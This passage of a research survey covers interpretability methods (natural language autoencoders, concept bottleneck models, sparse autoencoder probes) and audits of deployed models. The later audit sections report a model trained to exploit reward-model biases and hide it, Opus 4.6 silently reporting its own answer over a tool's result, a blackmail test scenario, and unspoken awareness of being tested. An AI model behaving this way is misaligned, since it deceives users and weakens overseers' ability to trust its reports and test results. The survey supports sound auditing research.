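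Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could equally have come from "right" or "up", the explanation "right or left" rules out "up" and earns a reward. On Gemma-3-12B, this lowered the share of false or unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, and the explanations were about as useful as before. The shares for the other two models fell from 84% to 72% and from 81% to 73%. Most claims are still false or unsupported because the new reward, like the old one, depends on the activation and not on whether the text is true.

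### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction would leave an explanation's most important claims untested. They distinguish between identifying an activation and saying what it does. Suppose the explanation is that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those words to find the right vector, so the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the score.

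If that claim does affect the reconstruction, it earns credit for moving the vector closer to the target, whether or not it is true. Šekrst and Geld interpret Anthropic's deletion experiment this way. In it, false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones, as expected if the score rewards closeness. True claims would then help most because they are usually the closest.

In the rhyme experiment, changing the explanation changed what the model wrote. Critics reply that this doesn't answer their objection, because the evidence came from steering the model and watching its output, without using the reconstruction score. They also doubt that the reward experiment reveals a belief, because the edited state could equally represent the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and steering would have the same effect in either case.

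This criticism applies less to the NLA's inventors than to readers who treat the explanations as a model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the objective does not require faithful text, and they supported their case studies with other methods. More troublingly, Šekrst and Geld argue that such support may be hardest to get for the claims people most want to check, such as that a model has a hidden goal. Except in deliberately constructed test cases, there is no record of the model's actual goal.

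But a claim about a goal can still have testable consequences. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the claim and running the reconstructor again. If the reconstructed vector doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. They also want each explanation to separate what identifies the state from what the state supposedly does, and to mark the second part as a hypothesis until it passes such a test.

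A high FVE shows that the text carries enough information for that particular reconstructor to get close to the activation. This is evidence that the text depends on the activation, which fluent wording alone can't provide. But a high FVE does not prove that a given sentence is true of the input, as the system with the false warm start shows, or that the model uses what the sentence describes. A reader can check whether the sentence is true by looking at the input, but checking whether the model uses what it describes takes an experiment on the model.

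## Networks built to decide through named concepts

The methods described so far look for words that fit the parts of a trained network. For a concept bottleneck model, designers instead choose a list of concepts first, train the network to score each one, and let it use only those scores to reach an answer. Each unit in the scoring layer therefore has a name from the start, and a user who disagrees with a score can change it. However, the restriction can lower accuracy, and a unit trained to match a concept may still carry other information.

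### Two maps and a correction

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and showed how to apply it to any modern network. One map, g, turns an input x into concept scores, and another map, f, turns the scores into an answer:

ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ).

A hypothetical model distinguishes two similar birds. The downy woodpecker has a short beak and spots on its outer tail feathers, while the hairy woodpecker has a long beak and usually no spots. The model misjudges the beak's length in a photograph of a downy woodpecker.

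| Concept | Score from g | Weight for downy | Weight for hairy | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white back | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| long beak | 0.8 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| spotted tail | 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 |

Downy gets 0.9 − 1.6 + 1.0 = 0.3 and hairy gets 0.9 + 1.6 − 1.0 = 1.5, so the answer is hairy. A user who doesn't know either species can still see that the beak is short and set "long beak" to 0. The totals then become 1.9 and −0.1, and the answer changes to downy.

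Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. An ordinary network identified 82.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 76% to 80% for the bottleneck models. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were ten signs that radiologists use to grade arthritis, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. These corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well a radiologist and the model would work together.

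The bottleneck also made the model less dependent on backgrounds. When each species had its own type of background in training and a different one in testing, the ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%.

The way the two maps learn affects what the scores mean. Researchers can train f on the true concept labels, separately from g. They can also train both maps together to minimise

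error in the answer + λ · error in the concepts.

Joint training gave the best accuracy on birds. But on X-rays, a joint model with a small λ did slightly worse when the researchers replaced its concept scores with the true values, because f had learned to rely on scores that had drifted away from the concepts.

### Concept lists from a language model

Koh and colleagues needed concept labels for all their training images. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues removed that requirement in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). They ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each category, the things people usually see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then delete entries that are long or nearly repeat another entry. They also delete entries that nearly repeat a category's name, because explaining a category by its own name is circular.

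CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept. A new layer on top of an existing network learns to reproduce the pattern of these scores, and the method drops any concept that the layer can't reproduce well. Finally, a linear layer learns to choose the category, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights for each category.

The ImageNet version has 4,505 concepts and reaches 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. It misclassified one photograph of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat. Setting the score for the concept "a hat" to zero corrected the answer. Oikarinen and colleagues also edited 10 of the model's 4.5 million final-layer weights by hand, which corrected 38 answers in the validation set but made 17 correct ones wrong. They advise against relying on the method in fields such as medicine, where CLIP's training may not cover enough of the subject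 and expert labels may already exist.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the approach to text. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, and a sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, scores how similar each training text is to each concept. A correction step then sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT listed it for a class other than the text's own. For example, a review labelled positive gets zero for every concept on the negative list, even if it complains about the price. The correction raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

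Removing the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp classifier changed its prediction from negative to positive on 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews described something as overpriced. It may have misjudged the other 21%, or the concept's unit may respond to more than overpricing.

Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts is enough to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore place a layer of unnamed units beside the named ones. To keep the concepts out of the unnamed layer, they train a classifier to detect them there and train the layer to make the classifier fail. With this training, turning up the unit for a news topic produced text on that topic 85% of the time, compared with 52% without it. But the news model has only four named concepts (world, sport, business and technology), so most of the information that determines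 each word still passes through the unnamed units.

### Finding the concepts before naming them

A language model can list concepts that the network is unable to detect. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), Rao, Mahajan and colleagues instead find the network's features first and name them afterward. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors, then name each feature with whichever of 20,000 common English words has the CLIP vector closest to the feature's dictionary direction. The same features serve as the bottleneck for several tasks, and only the final linear layer is trained for each task. With one of CLIP's image encoders, this classifier reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's vectors directly.

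A feature can only get a name that is in the word list. Two features for different kinds of bridge were both named "bridges" until the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list. When they instead removed "bridges", the features were named "prague" and "lisbon", after two cities with well-known bridges of those kinds. In a user study, people found less of a common theme in a feature's top images when its direction was further from the nearest word.

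Even imperfect names can help people repair a classifier. Rao and colleagues trained one to distinguish land birds from water birds, using photographs in which every bird appeared in its usual surroundings. Keeping only the bird-related concepts raised accuracy from 71.3% to 86.6% for land birds pictured on water, and from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds pictured on land. Accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings fell by less than two percentage points.

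Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHT*, apply the idea to image patches, so that each concept also has a location. They link a specific concept to a more general one if the general one is usually active in the same patches, as "turtle" might be wherever "turtle shell" is. They then combine the two concepts' directions to name the specific one.

### Adding missing concepts to a sparse autoencoder

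A dictionary learned without labels may lack the concept a user wants. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined a dictionary of 65,536 features trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs. It had no match for 27% of the concepts in one list made for ImageNet and 45% in another.

They also scored how well each feature matched its label from CLIP-Dissect, and whether activating the feature made a vision-language model name that label. Only 19% of features were above average on both scores. This share is a poor measure of how many features are good in absolute terms, because the cut-offs were the averages. But if the two scores were unrelated, 17% would pass both, so a well-matched label barely predicts whether a feature can steer the model.

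They delete the features with the lowest combined scores, keeping 30,000, and add new units for the missing concepts. The new units learn from CLIP's concept scores, as in the label-free method, and must also help reconstruct the activation. A further objective requires the concepts to be recoverable from the reconstruction.

Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability over the original dictionary. The gain in steerability ranged from 2.1% for an image generator to 27.5% for one vision-language model. The next table separates the effects of deleting and adding units for that vision-language model. Steerability here is the score when only the chosen unit is active.

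| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Features kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept and new together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from deleting weak features. This is bound to raise the average, because the same kinds of score decide which features to delete. The new units match their names better than the surviving features do, but steer the model slightly less well. They help mainly by covering concepts the dictionary had missed.

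### What a score carries besides its name

Information leakage occurs when concept scores carry information that the concepts' names don't express. Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common bird species that both always have red heads. Knowing that a bird has a red head doesn't help. But if g outputs a "red head" score of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other, f can tell them apart perfectly, while a user would read both scores as "yes".

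*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures this as concept-to-label leakage. For one concept, the score is

max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)),

where c is the true concept and ĉ the predicted score. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, and I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept provides 0 bits about the species and the predicted score provides 1, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value.

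A model can have low leakage without deciding through its concepts. Of the four designs compared in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the one with almost no leakage predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concept scores.

Rounding every score to yes or no would solve the problem in the example but would not prevent leakage in general. In the usual version of CUB, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. A network can therefore get all the concepts right by recognising the species and reproducing its list of attributes, even if the beak is out of view. The pattern of yes and no answers then works as a code for the species.

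In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately a model could identify birds if its concepts carried only the information they name. They trained classifiers on the attributes that annotators had recorded for each individual photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas published bottleneck models often exceed 70%. That gap is too large to ignore, although 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling. Each photograph had only one annotator, who could make mistakes, and a graded score can hold real visual evidence that a yes or no leaves out.

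Much of the extra accuracy came from using information from the whole bird. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted each concept score to a small patch of the photograph, the accuracy of a classifier using only the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores for wing, body and tail concepts were often based on the head.

This undermines corrections as well as explanations. If the "curved beak" score actually tracks the species, f learns to treat it as evidence of the species. When a user looks at the beak and corrects the score, the answer then changes for reasons that have little to do with the beak.

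### Accuracy when leakage is limited

One test for leakage is to replace the concepts with random words. If accuracy stays the same, it cannot depend on what the names mean. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran this test on VLG-CBM, a method that looks for each concept only in images of the class it belongs to. Using only one or two random words per decision, VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy on birds. Learning a concept that is present only in one class is almost the same as learning the class. The correction step in the text classifiers of Sun and colleagues also ties concepts to classes, so it carries the same risk.

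The number of concepts also affects how much the bottleneck restricts the final layer. If the layer below the bottleneck has 512 numbers and there are 512 concepts, a final layer that uses all the concept scores can usually recover the original numbers and make the same decisions as it could without the bottleneck. Limiting how many concepts a decision can use makes this harder.

De Santis and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same number of contributing concepts. For each image and class, they multiply every concept's score by its weight, ignore the signs, and count how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the products are 4, 3, 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the count is four, because the first four add up to 9.5 out of 10.

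Their own method, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the network it is meant to explain. A sparse autoencoder finds features in the network's activations, and GPT-4.1 names each one from images that activate it and images that don't. They treat the name only as a hypothesis, so GPT-4.1 then marks whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 images, and they train a new unit on those answers to use in the bottleneck in place of the feature. Naming and marking cost about $0.16 per concept. The table gives accuracy when an average of five concepts account for 95% of a decision.

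| Method | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no bottleneck | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-name, best CLIP encoder | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

With leakage limited in this way, the older methods score 14 to 36 percentage points below the original network, and M-CBM scores 3 to 7 points below it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to discover-then-name, which has to use CLIP's features, while the other methods build on networks trained for each task. The label-free method reached 74.3% accuracy on birds in its original paper, where each class could use 25 to 35 concepts.

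The limit reduces leakage without removing it. On birds, M-CBM beats its own random-word version when decisions use three to five concepts, but the difference disappears at ten or more. Even at five, random words do far better than guessing. Part of M-CBM's 73.7% may therefore have nothing to do with the meaning of its concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that restricting how much information passes from the input into the concept scores during training can also reduce leakage, without lowering accuracy.

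### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If the list for an animal classifier leaves out "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles, however well it scores the other concepts. When fewer concepts were available on the bird data, the models that limited leakage lost more accuracy than the others.

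On this view, some leakage is benign because it supplies information missing from the list of concepts, while correcting the concepts still works. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to answer well even when a user has set every concept to its true value. Critics say that users can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concept scores. Defenders reply that an incomplete list can't fully explain a decision even without leakage.

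This is a good argument for someone who mainly wants accurate answers and useful corrections. It is less reassuring to an auditor checking whether the model used a forbidden cue, because such a cue could affect the answer by the same route as a harmless one. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a problem of neural networks in general.

### Concepts without a word

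Some features missing from a bottleneck are hard to name. Oikarinen and colleagues found that telling two snake species apart may depend on fine patterns that are difficult to describe. Language models also suggest concepts that an image can't show, such as "warm to the touch" for skin lesions.

The AlphaZero study by Schut and colleagues, mentioned at the start of the report, tested whether people can learn concepts they have no word for. De Santis and colleagues cite the study as a reason to take concepts from the network instead of fixing them in advance. Schut and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the line of play it preferred from worse alternatives. They kept a direction only if a second network could learn the concept from example positions and AlphaZero's games expressed the concept better than human games did.

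The four grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied the moves AlphaZero preferred in those positions, and finally tried new positions with the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with this kind of puzzle. But it suggests that examples can convey a concept that has no name.

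Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want to name such concepts. They see interpretability as a communication problem, in which people need words both to understand machine concepts and to convey what they mean to machines. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations and precise enough to convey something that existing words don't.

In one demonstration, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words. Including one of the words in a prompt controlled the length of the answer, and including another made repeated answers more varied. Both words stand for ideas people already understood, so the demonstration shows people teaching a word to a model rather than learning one from it.

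Users would also need time to learn new words. M-CBM uses 2,648 concepts for ImageNet, and a user can correct one quickly only because the names are in ordinary English. New words would be more practical for the few concepts that matter most to a decision and that no existing phrase describes.

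## Practical tasks and audits of deployed models

Most of the tests so far measure how well a description fits a unit or an activation. Practical tests compare explanations with simpler methods on a task, such as catching harmful requests or finding out why a model misbehaves. On tasks that researchers could define in advance, simple methods have usually matched or beaten sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Explanations have been more helpful in investigations where nobody knew at the start what to look for.

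### Steering and detection on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods for detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. The tests used two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts per layer. Every concept was Neuronpedia's label for a feature in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, so a feature with exactly that label always existed. GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense. Methods that learn from examples got 144 texts per concept.

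For steering, a language model gave each text 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept).

A text with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.5. If any of the three ratings is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent text that leaves out the concept gets no credit.

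| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with relatively little compute by training small additions to its weights. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 learns a single direction from example texts and uses it both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it.

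Features chosen by label did badly at detection. When the researchers ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training texts, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionary often had a suitable feature that choosing by label missed. But even these features detected concepts only about as well as a classifier that just counts words, and they were no better for steering than the features chosen by label. Wu and colleagues attributed at least part of the SAEs' poor results to Neuronpedia's labels, which tended to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

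Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took up this point in *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to AxBench. They labelled features with the tags that people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. In their method, a feature predicts a tag for a post if the share of the post's tokens on which it is active passes a threshold, such as 10%. The method tries many thresholds, scores each pairing of feature and tag with a version of F1, and keeps the 50 best pairs per forum. It considers only tags with at least 50 posts and features that score well on a separate measure of their effect on the output.

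On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on that model. Prompting still did better, so the reply is only a partial reversal. Better labels explain only part of the gain. The features the method selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels, so some of the gain comes from choosing features that are good for steering. AxBench sampled its concepts without such a filter.

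Directions computed without an SAE still do better in other comparisons. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed a test of steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a chosen language. A difference of means scored 84.5 when computed in the residual stream and 42.3 when computed over SAE features. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend feature steering for products, since they regard it as controlled damage to the model. They value it in research, where successful steering can confirm that a label is right. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction had two parts. One part tracked a concept but did not affect the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Copying activations along this direction from one prompt to another passed the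 signal from the first part to the second, so the answer changed as predicted, but by a route that the model had not been using.

### Classifiers built from features

A classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on spurious patterns in its training data. Probes built on SAE features might therefore work well, especially when data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard types of classifier trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

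The comparison is between two hypothetical researchers, one with only the standard methods and one who also has SAE probes. Each picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on test data. Suppose an SAE probe has an AUC of 0.93 on the validation data and logistic regression has 0.92, but on the test data their AUCs are 0.90 and 0.91. The second researcher picks the SAE probe and gets a test AUC 0.01 lower than the first, who picks logistic regression.

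With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. SAE probes did not meaningfully help when there were few training examples or when one class was rare. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better when they corrupted the training labels, and it often did worse when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts.

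One of these failures involved a feature that was active on the English phrase for a living room but not the French one, a limit missing from its label. As a result, its AUC for detecting mentions of living rooms was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. Another feature was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" but picked out things connected with Italy with an AUC of 0.989.

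How useful SAE probes appear also depends on the methods they are compared with. When every method used only the last token's activation, SAE probes performed best on 2.2% of tasks. Letting them use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but adding a probe that learned which tokens to attend to the comparison lowered it to 8.7%. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a more favourable study of SAE classifiers had compared them with last-token probes, though other differences between the studies may also matter.

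Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a practical task in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model past its safety training. The hardest test used new datasets, new jailbreaks, and harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters.

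A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of about 0.999 on this test. Single SAE features did much worse. Probes with about 20 features worked on new prompts of familiar kinds but were less accurate on unfamiliar kinds, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chats closed about half of the gap. The SAEs had also discarded some relevant information, since a linear probe on their reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the hardest test than one on the original activations.

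After these and other disappointing results, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. The team kept SAEs as a tool and did not regard the failure as conclusive. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe much.

The team also argued that the usual average of explanation scores is misleading because it gives every feature equal weight. A dictionary could have thousands of rare features that each stand for one pair of words, and a few unreadable ones that are active almost everywhere and account for most of the reconstruction. Its average score would be high, but someone looking at an ordinary prompt would mostly see the unreadable features. Weighting each score by how often the feature is active avoids this problem.

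SAEs did help both groups find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this cue and others before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that did not match many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models then judged 1,000 of its sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. But logistic regression found the same sort of mislabelled sentences, so the SAE was a convenient way to find the problem, not the only way.

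### Looking for a hidden motive

In those datasets, the features drew attention to something that nobody had asked about. This matters more for audits than for classifiers, because an auditor may not know what kind of fault to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. The earlier researchers had then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

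An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. It could always talk to the model, and in some runs it also had an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a search tool for the training data, or a combination of these. To win, the agent had to do more than list odd habits in its report; it had to establish that the model knew these habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

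According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, agents without the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA on the response. The explanations described the chocolate as a case of known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for particular habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. It did not reliably help in any set-up.

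The NLA helped agents link a habit they had already noticed to its cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, and an NLA did not help them. Agents that had all the training data did worse, because they expected the fault to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. An NLA raised their win rate. An NLA therefore helps most when an auditor lacks the relevant data or searches the wrong data.

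The set-up gave the NLA two advantages. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held traces of the Oxford documents, although its own training texts did not include them. An auditor with access to a model's weights could also start from a copy. The choice of layer was the bigger advantage, because the researchers used one where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

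Even with the NLA, most investigations failed. If runs are independent, a set of ten would include at least one success 72 to 80% of the time, but the auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs to investigate real faults in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, and still did so after researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the drink's name appeared. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

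The model seemed to treat the users as native speakers of another language on very little evidence. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Anyone with access to the data can confirm this without relying on NLAs. Showing that the examples caused the fault would require another experiment, such as training without them.

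The other fault was that Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. A user asked it to work out a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on its own answer.

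To check this, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. When the model answered, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more on its own. SAE features helped test a specific hypothesis here, though they had not helped the agents find the hidden motive.

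The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't show whether the model meant to mislead the user.

### Three wrong answers about pictures

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, used SAE features to diagnose errors in a vision-language model, LLaVA-Next-8B. They trained an SAE with 32,768 features on the CLIP image encoder. Many features are active in any picture, so they multiplied each feature's activation at each patch by the attention that the model's output words paid to that patch. The features with the highest totals are most likely to have influenced the words.

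Lim and colleagues asked a model whether a cup was on a surface or on a hand, and it wrongly chose the surface. The hand was in a mitten, and features for gloves were active in the part of the picture that the model attended to. The researchers guessed that the model had not connected the gloves with the word "hand". When they changed the question to mention "a hand with a mitten", the model answered correctly.

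Another picture showed an elderly person standing with a walker, and the model answered that the person was sitting. Features for wheelchairs and for sitting were active, and setting them to zero changed the answer to standing. The third picture was an optical illusion that the model described as a duck, although features for rabbits were active too. Removing the duck features and strengthening the rabbit features led the model to describe a rabbit.

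The second and third cases test the features directly. The first is a weaker test, because the longer question gives the model new information and might have helped for some other reason. With only two possible answers, a change from sitting to standing is also weak evidence unless removing unrelated features does not change the answer. Three selected examples can't show how often such diagnoses are right. Lim and colleagues note that their tool suits interactive study and does not scale directly to large automated experiments. They also note that it doesn't trace what the language model does with the image features.

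### Signs of unspoken test awareness

Users of Opus 4.6 could see the Russian replies, and researchers could search for the training examples behind them, but nobody can look up what a model was treating as true about its situation. This matters for safety tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer without mentioning any suspicion that it was being tested, but an NLA explanation referred to "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

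To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and generated an explanation for each token. A language model then judged whether any explanation referred to a test. If at least one did, the transcript was counted as showing awareness of a test.

The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. According to Anthropic's announcement, the figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. It was under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

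The researchers took 4% as an approximate noise floor because the measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so results just above 5% are weak evidence on their own. Small errors also add up because the judge checks 50 explanations per transcript. If it wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of all transcripts. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 186 explanations and agreed with it 97% of the time, but that sample is too small to detect such a low error rate.

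Deciding what counts as awareness is also hard. A reference to a "GPQA-style question" counted, because GPQA is a well-known benchmark, but a reference to the format of an Indian chemistry exam did not. An explanation can mention a benchmark because the text looks like one, even if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the resemblance.

The researchers could not observe the true value of what they were measuring, so they changed things that should affect it and checked whether the measure moved as expected. One such check was the comparison between evaluations and real use. In another, they computed a direction from two matched prompts, only one of which told the model that it was being tested. Adding this direction to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. This shows that the NLA responds to the direction, but a direction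 taken from prompts about testing might make the NLA write about tests even if it had no effect on what the model did.

They also had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though several differences were within the noise. This check uses only normal inputs, so it avoids the problem with the added direction. But the rewriting also removed the lettered answer options, and the NLA might have been responding to such signs of a benchmark.

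The measure also misses cases where the model suspects a test. On the blackmail test, the model stated this suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Even the explanations for tokens next to these statements did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a result of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time, and they recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions. A drop after a test is rewritten can suggest that the new prompts are more realistic, but a low figure doesn't show that the model mistook the test for real use.

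Outside reviewers can check how a developer presents its evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR had access to an unredacted version and thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly. Such a review can correct a misleading account of the evidence but can't supply the missing record of what the model treated as true.

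Simpler methods might also detect test awareness. One could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, though it might work this out only when asked, or might not answer honestly. A linear probe would take far less computation than an NLA, and could be trained on examples from the pair of prompts used to derive the steering direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that probes might also work.
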